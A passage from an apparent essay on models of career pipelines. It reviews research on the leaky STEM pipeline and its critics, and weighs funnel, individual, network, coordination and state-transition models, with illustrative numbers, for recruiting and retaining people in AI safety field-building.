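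Researchers can test this version of the model. If it is right, most scientists should have started early and passed through each stage, women should leave at higher rates than men, and each departure should leave the field smaller.

### How many scientists started early?

*Problematizing the STEM Pipeline Metaphor* (Cannady, Greenwald and Harris, 2014) traced back the paths of people who had reached the end of the pipeline. It used data from a national study that had followed students since 1988, when they were in eighth grade and about 13 or 14 years old. The paper's two main signs of an early start were taking calculus at school and expressing an early interest in a STEM degree or career.

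According to UNT Libraries (2014), 430 people from the study went into STEM careers, and 72.7% of them had shown neither sign. Other accounts of the same article disagree. One is *The (STEM)2 Network*, a paper on reforming undergraduate teaching, and another is an essay by a neuroscience teacher in Inside Higher Ed:

| Account | What it reports | People missing at least one sign |
|---|---|---|
| UNT Libraries | 72.7% had neither | At least 72.7% |
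| *The (STEM)2 Network* | 23% had both, 61% had one, 16% had neither | 77% |
| Inside Higher Ed | 39% had both | 61% |

The share with neither sign can't be both 72.7% and 16%. The higher figure may be the share missing at least one sign, which would put it close to 77%. According to the article's abstract, which gives the safest summary, the pipeline doesn't describe the route taken by "nearly half" of scientists and engineers. The accounts may differ partly because some define the expected route more strictly than others.

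The route also varied between fields. People who went into computing or the life sciences were twice as likely to lack early mathematics and interest as those who went into physical science, mathematics or engineering. A single conversion rate for all of science would hide this difference. Cannady and his co-authors propose thinking in terms of pathways and describe four typical ones.

As with members of university groups, the share of scientists who had an early start is different from the share of early starters who become scientists, and the second could be high even if the first is low. A school could still reasonably recommend calculus to a pupil who wants to be an engineer, but a government that estimated the number of future engineers by counting calculus students could miss many of them.

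### Did women leave more often than men?

Miller and Wai (2015), in *The bachelor's to Ph.D. STEM pipeline no longer leaks more women*, tested the claim about women at one stage, from first degree to PhD. Following students through this stage is expensive, because few go on and some take more than a decade. Miller and Wai instead used two national surveys from 2010 that asked people which degrees they held and when they got them. One covered about 77,000 college graduates and the other about 31,000 people with doctorates. To estimate the share who continued, they divided the estimated number of PhDs by the estimated number of first degrees in the same field.

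Their estimates imply these rates for US citizens in engineering, mathematics, computing and physical science:

| Year of first degree | Men who earned a PhD | Women who earned a PhD |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–75 | 5.1% | 3.2% |
| 1976–80 | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| 1981–85 | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| 1986–90 | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| 1991–95 | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| 1996–2000 | 3.0% | 2.8% |

The pipeline leaked in the 1970s and 1980s, when women were 0.6–0.7 times as likely as men to go on to a PhD. By the 1990s, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The life sciences followed a similar pattern.

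But the gap closed mainly because fewer men continued. The share of women who earned a PhD stayed at around 3%, while the share of men fell from more than 5% to about the same level. Later graduates had less time to finish a PhD, which lowers their rates somewhat, but the gap also closed when Miller and Wai counted the same number of years for every group. The pattern differed by field, with men's rate falling in mathematics and computing and women's rising in physical science. The overall result might please someone who wanted equal treatment, but someone who wanted more scientists would see that the pipeline was losing more people. David Miller notes in an essay for Inside Higher Ed that even the second person might be pleased if universities were producing too many PhDs.

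Equal rates also don't prove equal treatment. In one experiment, academics ignored emails from prospective female graduate students more often than emails from men. Women who reached a science degree despite such obstacles might have been unusually determined, which could have hidden the effect of discrimination. Miller and Wai doubt that this explains their result, because the obstacles were probably worse in the 1970s, when women were less likely to continue.

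Most of the gap between men and women opened earlier. Women earned about 25% of first degrees in these fields, and that share would have risen to only 27% if they had stayed in the fields during college at the same rate as men. Speer, in *Bye bye Ms. American Sci*, reached a compatible conclusion by dividing the gap in STEM careers between six stages, from high school to mid-career. Differences in preparation before college accounted for 35% of the gap, the choice of a first major for 26%, and the other stages together for the remaining 39%. Speer's method is itself a pipeline model, and its results give colleges a good reason to look at who chooses science as well as who leaves it.

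### Does every departure leave the field smaller?

*Reconceptualizing STEM college pathways* (Salzman, Douglas and Khudododov, 2025) used national surveys of students who entered US four-year colleges in 2004 and 2012. In both groups, more students graduated in STEM than had started out intending to study it, even though about a third of those who had intended to study it graduated in something else. A pipeline with leaks and no side entrances couldn't produce this increase.

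Of 100 students who intend to study STEM and finish a degree, 67 stay in STEM and 33 switch to other subjects. If the graduating STEM class is larger than 100, then more than 33 of its members, or about a third, must have started elsewhere.

The published version, *Reconceptualizing college STEM pathways* (2026), reports that just under 20% of STEM graduates began in a different major. The rest of the newcomers were presumably students who hadn't declared one. The Heldrich Center's *New Research Finds College STEM Pathways Are a Two-Way Street* (2026), a summary from the Rutgers research centre where two of the researchers work, includes undeclared students in that one in five. That doesn't fit the other figures, because 67 people would then be about 80% of a class of only 84.

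A more serious limit is that the study covers only students who finished a degree within six years, so college dropouts are missing from both the starting group and the count of leavers. *How Have Rates of Persistence, Loss, and Relocation Changed*, a chapter that draws on national data, reports that 28% of STEM majors switch to another subject and a further 20% leave college without a degree.

| Of 100 students who start in STEM | Number |
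|---|---|
| Graduate in STEM | 52 |
| Graduate in another subject | 28 |
| Leave without a degree | 20 |

Of the 80 who graduate, 28 (35%) switched, which is close to the Rutgers figure of about a third. The Rutgers study shows that enough people enter late to replace those 28, but it doesn't show whether enough do to replace the dropouts as well, which would take 48.

Colleges can't treat every change of subject as a loss to the country's supply of scientists, because other students switch into science. But a student who leaves with debts and no degree may well be a preventable loss. The 48% leakage rate counts both those who switch subjects and those who leave without a degree. Switching has also fallen, from an estimated 44% in 1991 to 28%.

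Salzman and colleagues want colleges to put more effort into attracting enrolled students from other subjects. An engineering department could, for example, run a good first-year course for them instead of spending its whole budget on keeping students who chose engineering at 18. Miller and Wai make a similar recommendation for women. They expect that bringing women into science from other fields at the same rate as men would raise women's share of degrees more than preventing female students from leaving.

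### What is wrong with the picture?

Other critics object to what the metaphor implies about the people who leave. Some drawings of the pipeline show them running into a drain, and in a 2013 Twitter discussion one user felt that anyone who mentioned the leaky pipeline was calling them "a drip". Miller points out in Inside Higher Ed that Margaret Thatcher and Angela Merkel were both leaks from science. Miller is also a leak by his own study's definition, because he moved into psychology after a first degree in physics. He later worked with computer scientists and a bioengineer on a system to warn schools about struggling pupils, and says they doubled its performance in some cases. He adds that men leave too, but that people mostly use the metaphor to describe women.

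The number of leaks also depends on which jobs count as science. In 1995 NSF counted 3.2 million scientists and engineers, but another 3.1 million people said their jobs were closely or somewhat related to their science or engineering degrees. About a third of those 3.1 million were managers, and 11% taught in schools. Under a narrow definition, nearly half of the people using a science or engineering degree at work would count as having leaked out of science.

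A second complaint is that the model draws attention to the supply of people and away from the places where they would work. Scientific American's *Beyond "The Pipeline"* argues that more training won't solve science's problems with diversity unless people from all backgrounds want to work there. The author supports training programs, and benefited from several, but objects to relying on them alone.

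*Antarctica just has this hero factor…*, a study of women in Australian polar research, reports that women made up half of Australia's postgraduate students in science and medicine but only 20% of its senior academics in those subjects. Some of that gap may exist because senior academics trained when fewer women studied science. But if harassment, childcare or promotion rules are pushing women out, recruiting more female students will expose more women to the same problems.

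Looking only at supply can also hurt students. Black and Stephan studied bioinformatics, the use of computing in biology, from 2001 to 2004. Universities opened many new programs and enrolled more students, so a count of people moving through the courses would have looked excellent throughout, even though industry jobs largely fell.

Critics also dislike the assumption that one route is normal. Mitchell Stevens, quoted by the Stanford Graduate School of Education, says the image implies that students know where they are going when they arrive, although universities exist partly to help them find out. The neuroscience teacher in Inside Higher Ed often met young women who did well in class but insisted they were no good at science, sometimes because they hadn't concentrated on it at school. The teacher couldn't remember a man saying this. These are one person's recollections, but they suggest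 that the pipeline model could discourage students from trying science at 20 if it leads them to believe they had to start at 14.

### The braided river

The best-developed alternative to the pipeline comes from earth scientists. In a 2021 article in Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, Rebecca Batchelor and five colleagues proposed the braided river as a model for scientific careers. A braided river is wide and shallow, with many channels that separate, rejoin and change position. In this model, people can join from many streams, move between channels, slow down, and return after time away.

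The proposal has practical consequences at each point:

- **Joining:** Many students discover geoscience through an optional course at college, but few community colleges and minority-serving institutions offer one. Universities could work with them to provide courses and make transfers easier. Employers could offer short courses and certificates to people from other professions.
- **Changing pace:** Universities could alter their timetables for graduation, promotion and tenure, and employers could offer realistic part-time work and reasonable maternity leave.
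- **Returning:** Funders could reserve grants for mid-career scientists who have been away.
- **Finding support:** Scientists could have several mentors throughout their careers, so that their progress doesn't depend on one gatekeeper.

A pipeline model has no obvious place for grants to people who return, because its flow goes only one way. In the river model, these grants are an ordinary part of the system. If a geologist left for three years to raise a child and then returned, a university using the river model would record a break instead of a departure and an unexplained arrival.

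Alemán-Díaz and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in a cell-biology journal. They argue that decades of attempts to diversify science have achieved little lasting change, and that thinking in terms of a leaky pipeline can make it harder to design better programmes. They combine the river metaphor with theories of how people choose and develop careers, and give examples of organisations that have applied these ideas. They also accept that the pipeline metaphor has had "some utility".

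The river model describes many careers well but is less useful for prediction. The pipeline model's developers made a forecast specific enough for Congress to find that it was wrong. A river model that allows every route can't be tested this way unless its supporters specify which routes matter and how many people take them. Case studies can show that an idea works somewhere, but a university choosing between a return grant and another scholarship would still need to compare the results of the two.

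### Where does a pipeline fit?

Miller and Wai want to replace the pipeline metaphor but concede that it may describe academic careers after the PhD quite well. A student who arrives at college planning to study history can still graduate in physics, but someone with a history PhD has almost no chance of becoming a physics professor without earning another PhD. When nearly everyone has to enter at the same point, a drop in headcount at the next stage is a much better guide to who has left.

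The size of the leak varies by field. In biology, women make up a substantially smaller share of applicants for tenure-track jobs at research universities than of PhD recipients. The gap is far smaller in physics and engineering, although those fields have fewer women to begin with. A biology department that wants more female professors therefore needs to ask why qualified women aren't applying, while a physics department needs more women to enter the field.

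The strongest argument for keeping some kind of count at each career stage is that, without one, universities would have had trouble showing that women were once less likely than men to continue to a PhD, or that this difference had disappeared. *Antarctica just has this hero factor…* acknowledges that the pipeline metaphor helps researchers focus on where people leave and why, though it may also lead them to patch a leak without changing what caused it.

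A staged model is reliable when few people enter late and nobody can skip a stage. If 2% of the people at a stage entered late, a forecast based only on those who started at the beginning will count 98 of every 100. If a third entered late, as in the Rutgers study, it will count only 67. It will miss even more if the number of late entrants rises when employers offer more jobs, as Boylan expected in 1985.

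When a stage has no room, the effect depends on whether people can skip that stage. If a university closes its only physics PhD program, students who can't move lose a route to becoming physicists. If a school stops teaching calculus, its pupils will find it harder to become engineers, but some will learn calculus at college and become engineers anyway. AI safety is more like the second case, since people have joined it mid-career without a fellowship.

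## What would a better model look like?

If people can enter AI safety late, or leave and come back, a model that allows for this will describe the field better than a funnel does. But field-builders mostly need a model to help them decide things like whether to run another introductory course or help people who have drifted away. A more realistic model is worth the extra trouble only if it would change some of those decisions.

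### Following the person

In *The funnel or the individual* (2021), Agarwalla and Khandelwal made two main objections to the Centre for Effective Altruism's funnel. The funnel defines people by their contribution to the movement, so someone who does a lot of good elsewhere doesn't advance. It also assumes that people move in one direction, which may suggest that the direct route to the core is best for everybody.

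They argue that the funnel therefore leaves out several groups. One is the wider network of people who use the movement's ideas in their work or donations but are rarely involved in it. Another is "the middle", active members who may never reach the core, or who need years before they make a big change. The funnel also leaves out people who quit the movement, partly because those who stay are easier to count.

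Their evidence comes from about 22 in-depth interviews that Agarwalla and Benjamin Skubi held between July and September 2019, with follow-ups in February 2020. The interviewees were effective altruists who were seriously considering a career change or in the middle of one. Agarwalla and Khandelwal sorted the stories into five stages: discovery, learning, exploration and engagement, entry or transition, and long-term retention (more than five years). These stages describe a person's relationship with the ideas, and people can take different paths through them.

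Carla, for example, had worked as a technical AI researcher but found that research didn't suit her. She felt guilty about this, and took a while to decide to work in mental health instead. In a funnel into AI safety, she would count only as a loss, whereas an adviser using the individual model would try to help her find other useful work. Daniel had little contact with the community and skipped the exploration stage. He retrained as a nurse practitioner, a well-paid job with a low risk of automation, and planned to donate half his income.

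The interviews show that such paths exist, but the sample was poorly suited to studying people who leave, since everyone in it was still thinking about a career change. A follow-up after five to seven months also can't show who stays for five years. Agarwalla and Khandelwal found it hard to fit the varied stories into common stages, and call their diagram "far from perfect or complete".

They also concede that the individual model doesn't account for how much more some people contribute than others, is harder to track, and may not help an organiser decide whom to help first. They recommend the funnel for hiring or for finding members to run events. Agarwalla agreed with a reader who suggested that the two models were complementary. The individual model would mostly change how an organiser advises people and would do little to help a funder divide a budget.

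Another reader proposed measuring people's beliefs, actions and attendance separately. Some regulars at that reader's group came mainly for the conversation and probably the free pizza, and didn't become noticeably more eager to act on the ideas. A group that counted only attendance would mistake their turning up for progress.

### The wider network

Nash (2019) suggests in *Community vs network* that most of effective altruism's impact may come from people outside its community. In Nash's rough picture, 10% of people who know about the movement are in the community and 90% are in a looser network. Some people in the network have 10 to 20 years' experience in government, business or universities, and look for advice only when they change jobs or make a donation.

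If the average person in each group does equal good, the network accounts for 90% of the total. If the average community member does three times as much good as the average person in the network, the network still does three times as much overall (90 against 30). The two totals are equal when the average community member does nine times as much.

Readers thought the real ratio could be much higher, though nobody had the data to settle the question. One pointed out that people in effective altruism often describe the most effective members as having 100 or 1,000 times the impact of someone on the fringes. Nash replied that the network probably contains exceptional people too, and that organisations don't necessarily attribute such differences to involvement in the community. The reader accepted this but noted that the two averages would be very different if exceptional people were even slightly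 more common in one group than the other.

The total isn't enough to decide where an organiser should work, either. Another reader expected the community to have much less influence over the network than over its own members. But some help for the network takes few resources. Nash recommends giving people one to three useful contacts instead of getting them to many events, and organising more groups around a career or cause instead of a city. A security engineer might then meet other security engineers who work on AI without first joining a student-style discussion group.

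### Coordination between fields

Nash developed a related idea in *Effective Altruism as Coordination & Field Incubation* (2022). Effective altruism would help people choose a cause, then connect them to a separate field with its own conferences, career advice and support for groups. A general conference would mainly serve people who hadn't chosen a cause and people who could help them choose.

This would also shorten the route into some fields. Organisers often lead people from effective altruism to longtermism (concern for the long-term future), then to existential risk, and finally to a particular risk such as engineered diseases. If half the people drop out at each step, 12.5% reach the end. Some of those who drop out might have been happy to work on preventing pandemics without accepting the whole argument.

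When Nash listed gaps in 2022, AI alignment had career advice, but the field coordinated mainly through some small conferences run by an organisation with a wider remit. Nash thought organisations devoted to one cause usually put research first and ranked community building third or fourth, so it was often done badly or not at all. AI safety has since gained organisations, such as Kairos, that put field-building first.

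Separate fields can also make it harder for people to change their minds. One reader of Nash's first post said that two years earlier they would have joined a group on global poverty or climate change, and thought that having friends and contacts there would have made them less likely to switch later. Nash thought the bigger risk was that people would leave if nobody addressed the questions they came with.

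### A model with a way back

A state-transition model gives the objections to the funnel a mathematical form. It divides people into states and estimates the share who move from each state to another every year. In a simple version for AI safety, everyone is learning about the field, employed in it, or lapsed, which means doing neither. These rates are invented:

| State this year | Learning next year | Employed next year | Lapsed next year |
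|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Employed | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Lapsed | 10% | 0% | 90% |

If 1,000 people start as learners, then after one year 500 are still learning, 200 are employed and 300 have lapsed. Applying the same rates again gives the second year:

Employed = (200 × 0.90) + (500 × 0.20) = 280

Learning = (500 × 0.50) + (300 × 0.10) = 280

Lapsed = (300 × 0.90) + (500 × 0.30) + (200 × 0.10) = 440

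A funnel that counted everyone who found a job would show 300 successes by then, although 20 of them have already left. It would also count the 30 lapsed people who started learning again as losses. By year five there have been about 420 hires, but only 311 people are employed.

The model makes retention and return visible as things a program could change. This table shows how many people would be employed after changing one part of the example at a time:

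| Change | After 2 years | After 5 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | 311 | 250 |
| 10% more learners at the start | 308 | 342 | 275 |
| 25% of learners find jobs each year and 25% lapse | 350 | 383 | 294 |
| 5% of workers lapse each year instead of 10% | 290 | 362 | 400 |
| 20% of lapsed people resume learning each year instead of 10% | 280 | 339 | 364 |

Helping learners find jobs raises employment most in the first five years, but improving retention raises it more in the long run. Encouraging people to return has no effect on employment at the two-year mark, because someone who resumes learning in the second year can't find a job until the third. A funder who reviewed the program at that point might close it. However, the long-run effects take decades to appear, so anyone with short AI timelines should give most weight to the earlier columns.

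The table doesn't include costs, and some of these changes may be much harder to achieve than others. Like the basic funnel formula, the model also leaves out limits on the number of jobs. If the number of jobs were fixed, better retention wouldn't increase the number of people employed, because each person who stayed would mean one less vacancy. It could still give the field more people with enough experience to supervise others.

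### Keeping people and getting them back

*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) argues that field-builders pay too little attention to retention. Someone who finds a job and leaves six months later still counts as a success in most conversion statistics. People may leave for ordinary reasons, such as a bad manager, a poorly chosen role or a move that doesn't work for a partner. Its author spent a summer in the Generator Residency and saw one well-connected resident burn out quickly and return to a more conventional path.

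The post cites a survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, in which 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The respondents chose to take part, and many people who consider leaving a job stay, so these figures can't serve as the model's yearly departure rate. But they give employers a reason to find out whether better management would keep people longer.

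People who have left already know something about the field, so getting them back may be cheaper than finding new people. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* suggests a database of former members of effective altruism groups whom organisers could contact again. Under the state-transition model, such a project should compare the share of contacted people who resume with the share among similar people whom nobody contacted.

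### Where would the rates come from?

The National Research Council's *The Use of Multi-State Life Tables* (1997) applied this kind of model to American biomedical and behavioural scientists. Its states were employment in the field, employment outside it, and no employment. The panel used the model to calculate how many new entrants a field needs:

Entrants needed = growth + deaths, retirements and moves to other fields − arrivals from other fields

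An AI safety version could help decide how many people programs should train. If 10% of a field of 1,100 people leave in a year, the field needs 385 entrants, including people from other fields, to grow by 25% that year. If only 5% leave, it needs 330.

The panel could estimate its rates because a national survey had followed the same people with doctorates every two years since 1973. Between 1985 and 1991, about 3.6% of biomedical scientists moved to another field in each two-year period. The average rates were fairly stable over time but varied a lot with age, so the panel calculated them separately for each age group. But the National Research Council warned that such models give only "a very rough estimate". Many scientists with foreign degrees were missing from the data, and the model didn't allow for people changing their plans when jobs became scarce.

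Publication records offer a way to estimate turnover without a survey. Boothby, Milojević and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent churn of early career researchers*, used the records of 3.5 million researchers in the United States. They treated a person's first paper as entry and the last as departure, and corrected for people who stop publishing for a while and then resume. On average, 11% of researchers left each year and 1.26 people entered for each one who left:

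Growth = share who leave × (entrants per leaver − 1) = 0.11 × 0.26 ≈ 2.9% a year

Fields with very different turnover can grow at similar rates. Chemistry lost 13% of its researchers a year and gained 1.18 for each one who left, while earth and space science lost 7% and gained 1.48. Both grew by 2–3% a year, but a newcomer to chemistry had less chance of a long career. Boothby and colleagues also found that people left at the highest rate in their first few years, so a realistic model would separate new employees from established ones.

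This method would work for some AI safety researchers but would miss most people in operations and policy. It also can't distinguish a recent departure from a long gap between papers.

An AI safety version would need data that follows the same people every year, whatever they are doing, and no one appears to publish it. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found 13 people who had done both MATS and SPAR, but doesn't show which program they did first. Effective altruism's regular survey can link some people's answers over time, but it can track the average respondent over only 1.3 surveys, according to Rethink Priorities' *Engagement*.

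Losing touch with people can badly distort a retention rate. Wildeford reports in *EA Survey 2018* that 1.7% of members of Giving What We Can left each year and another 4.7% stopped responding. The yearly loss is therefore between 1.7% and 6.4%, depending on how many of the unresponsive members had also left. Estimates of the share of effective altruists who remained after four or five years ranged from 16% to 74%. The lowest estimate came from matching email addresses, which people often change.

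A useful record for AI safety would include each person's state, the date they entered it and, if they left or returned, the reason. Programs would need to agree on what counts as lapsed and get consent to link their records. Two people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* independently asked for public information on the skills the field has and lacks, so there is some demand for a better picture of the workforce.

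### Why keep the funnel?

A funnel is quick to draw and makes disagreements easy to spot. *A visualization of some orgs in the AI safety pipeline* took no more than an hour to make and describes itself as a "super rough draft". It was made in the hope that readers would notice where their own beliefs differed, for instance about how many people each program could take.

A simple diagram can also expose a missing step. In the 2026 map of suspected leaks, Roman asks readers to imagine themselves as a student or a mid-career professional and notice where they would get lost. Even without conversion rates, this exercise can show, for example, that people who want to learn about strategy have no equivalent of ARENA's engineering bootcamp. Roman also worries that the pipeline treats people as dots to push through a machine, but readers can use the diagram as a checklist without thinking of people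 that way.

Richer models need more data than a small program can collect. The three-state model requires six independent rates, and a model with five states requires 20. If a fellowship follows 20 lapsed alumni and two return, the true rate of return could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. Someone who preferred recruitment could choose a rate near the bottom of that range, and someone who preferred a program for returners could choose one near the top, without contradicting the data. Models without numbers, such as the braided river, are even easier to fit to a conclusion someone already prefers.

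### Choosing a model

Each model is most useful for a different kind of decision:

| Decision | Most useful model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Where should a course send its graduates next? | Funnel | Whether the next program has room |
| How should an adviser help someone whose plans have failed? | Individual | Whom to advise first |
| Should an organiser offer experienced professionals meetings or introductions? | Network | How much good either group does |
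| Should a cause have its own conference and support organisation? | Coordination | Whether people would choose a cause too early |
| Should a funder pay for recruitment, retention or return? | State-transition | What each costs and whether there are enough jobs |

Most individual programs should probably keep the funnel, add two categories for people who have lapsed and people who have returned, and record the date of each change. That would take a spreadsheet and a yearly check of every former participant. A full state-transition model makes more sense for a large funder, or for several programs that can combine their records, because they would have enough people to estimate how often people move between states.
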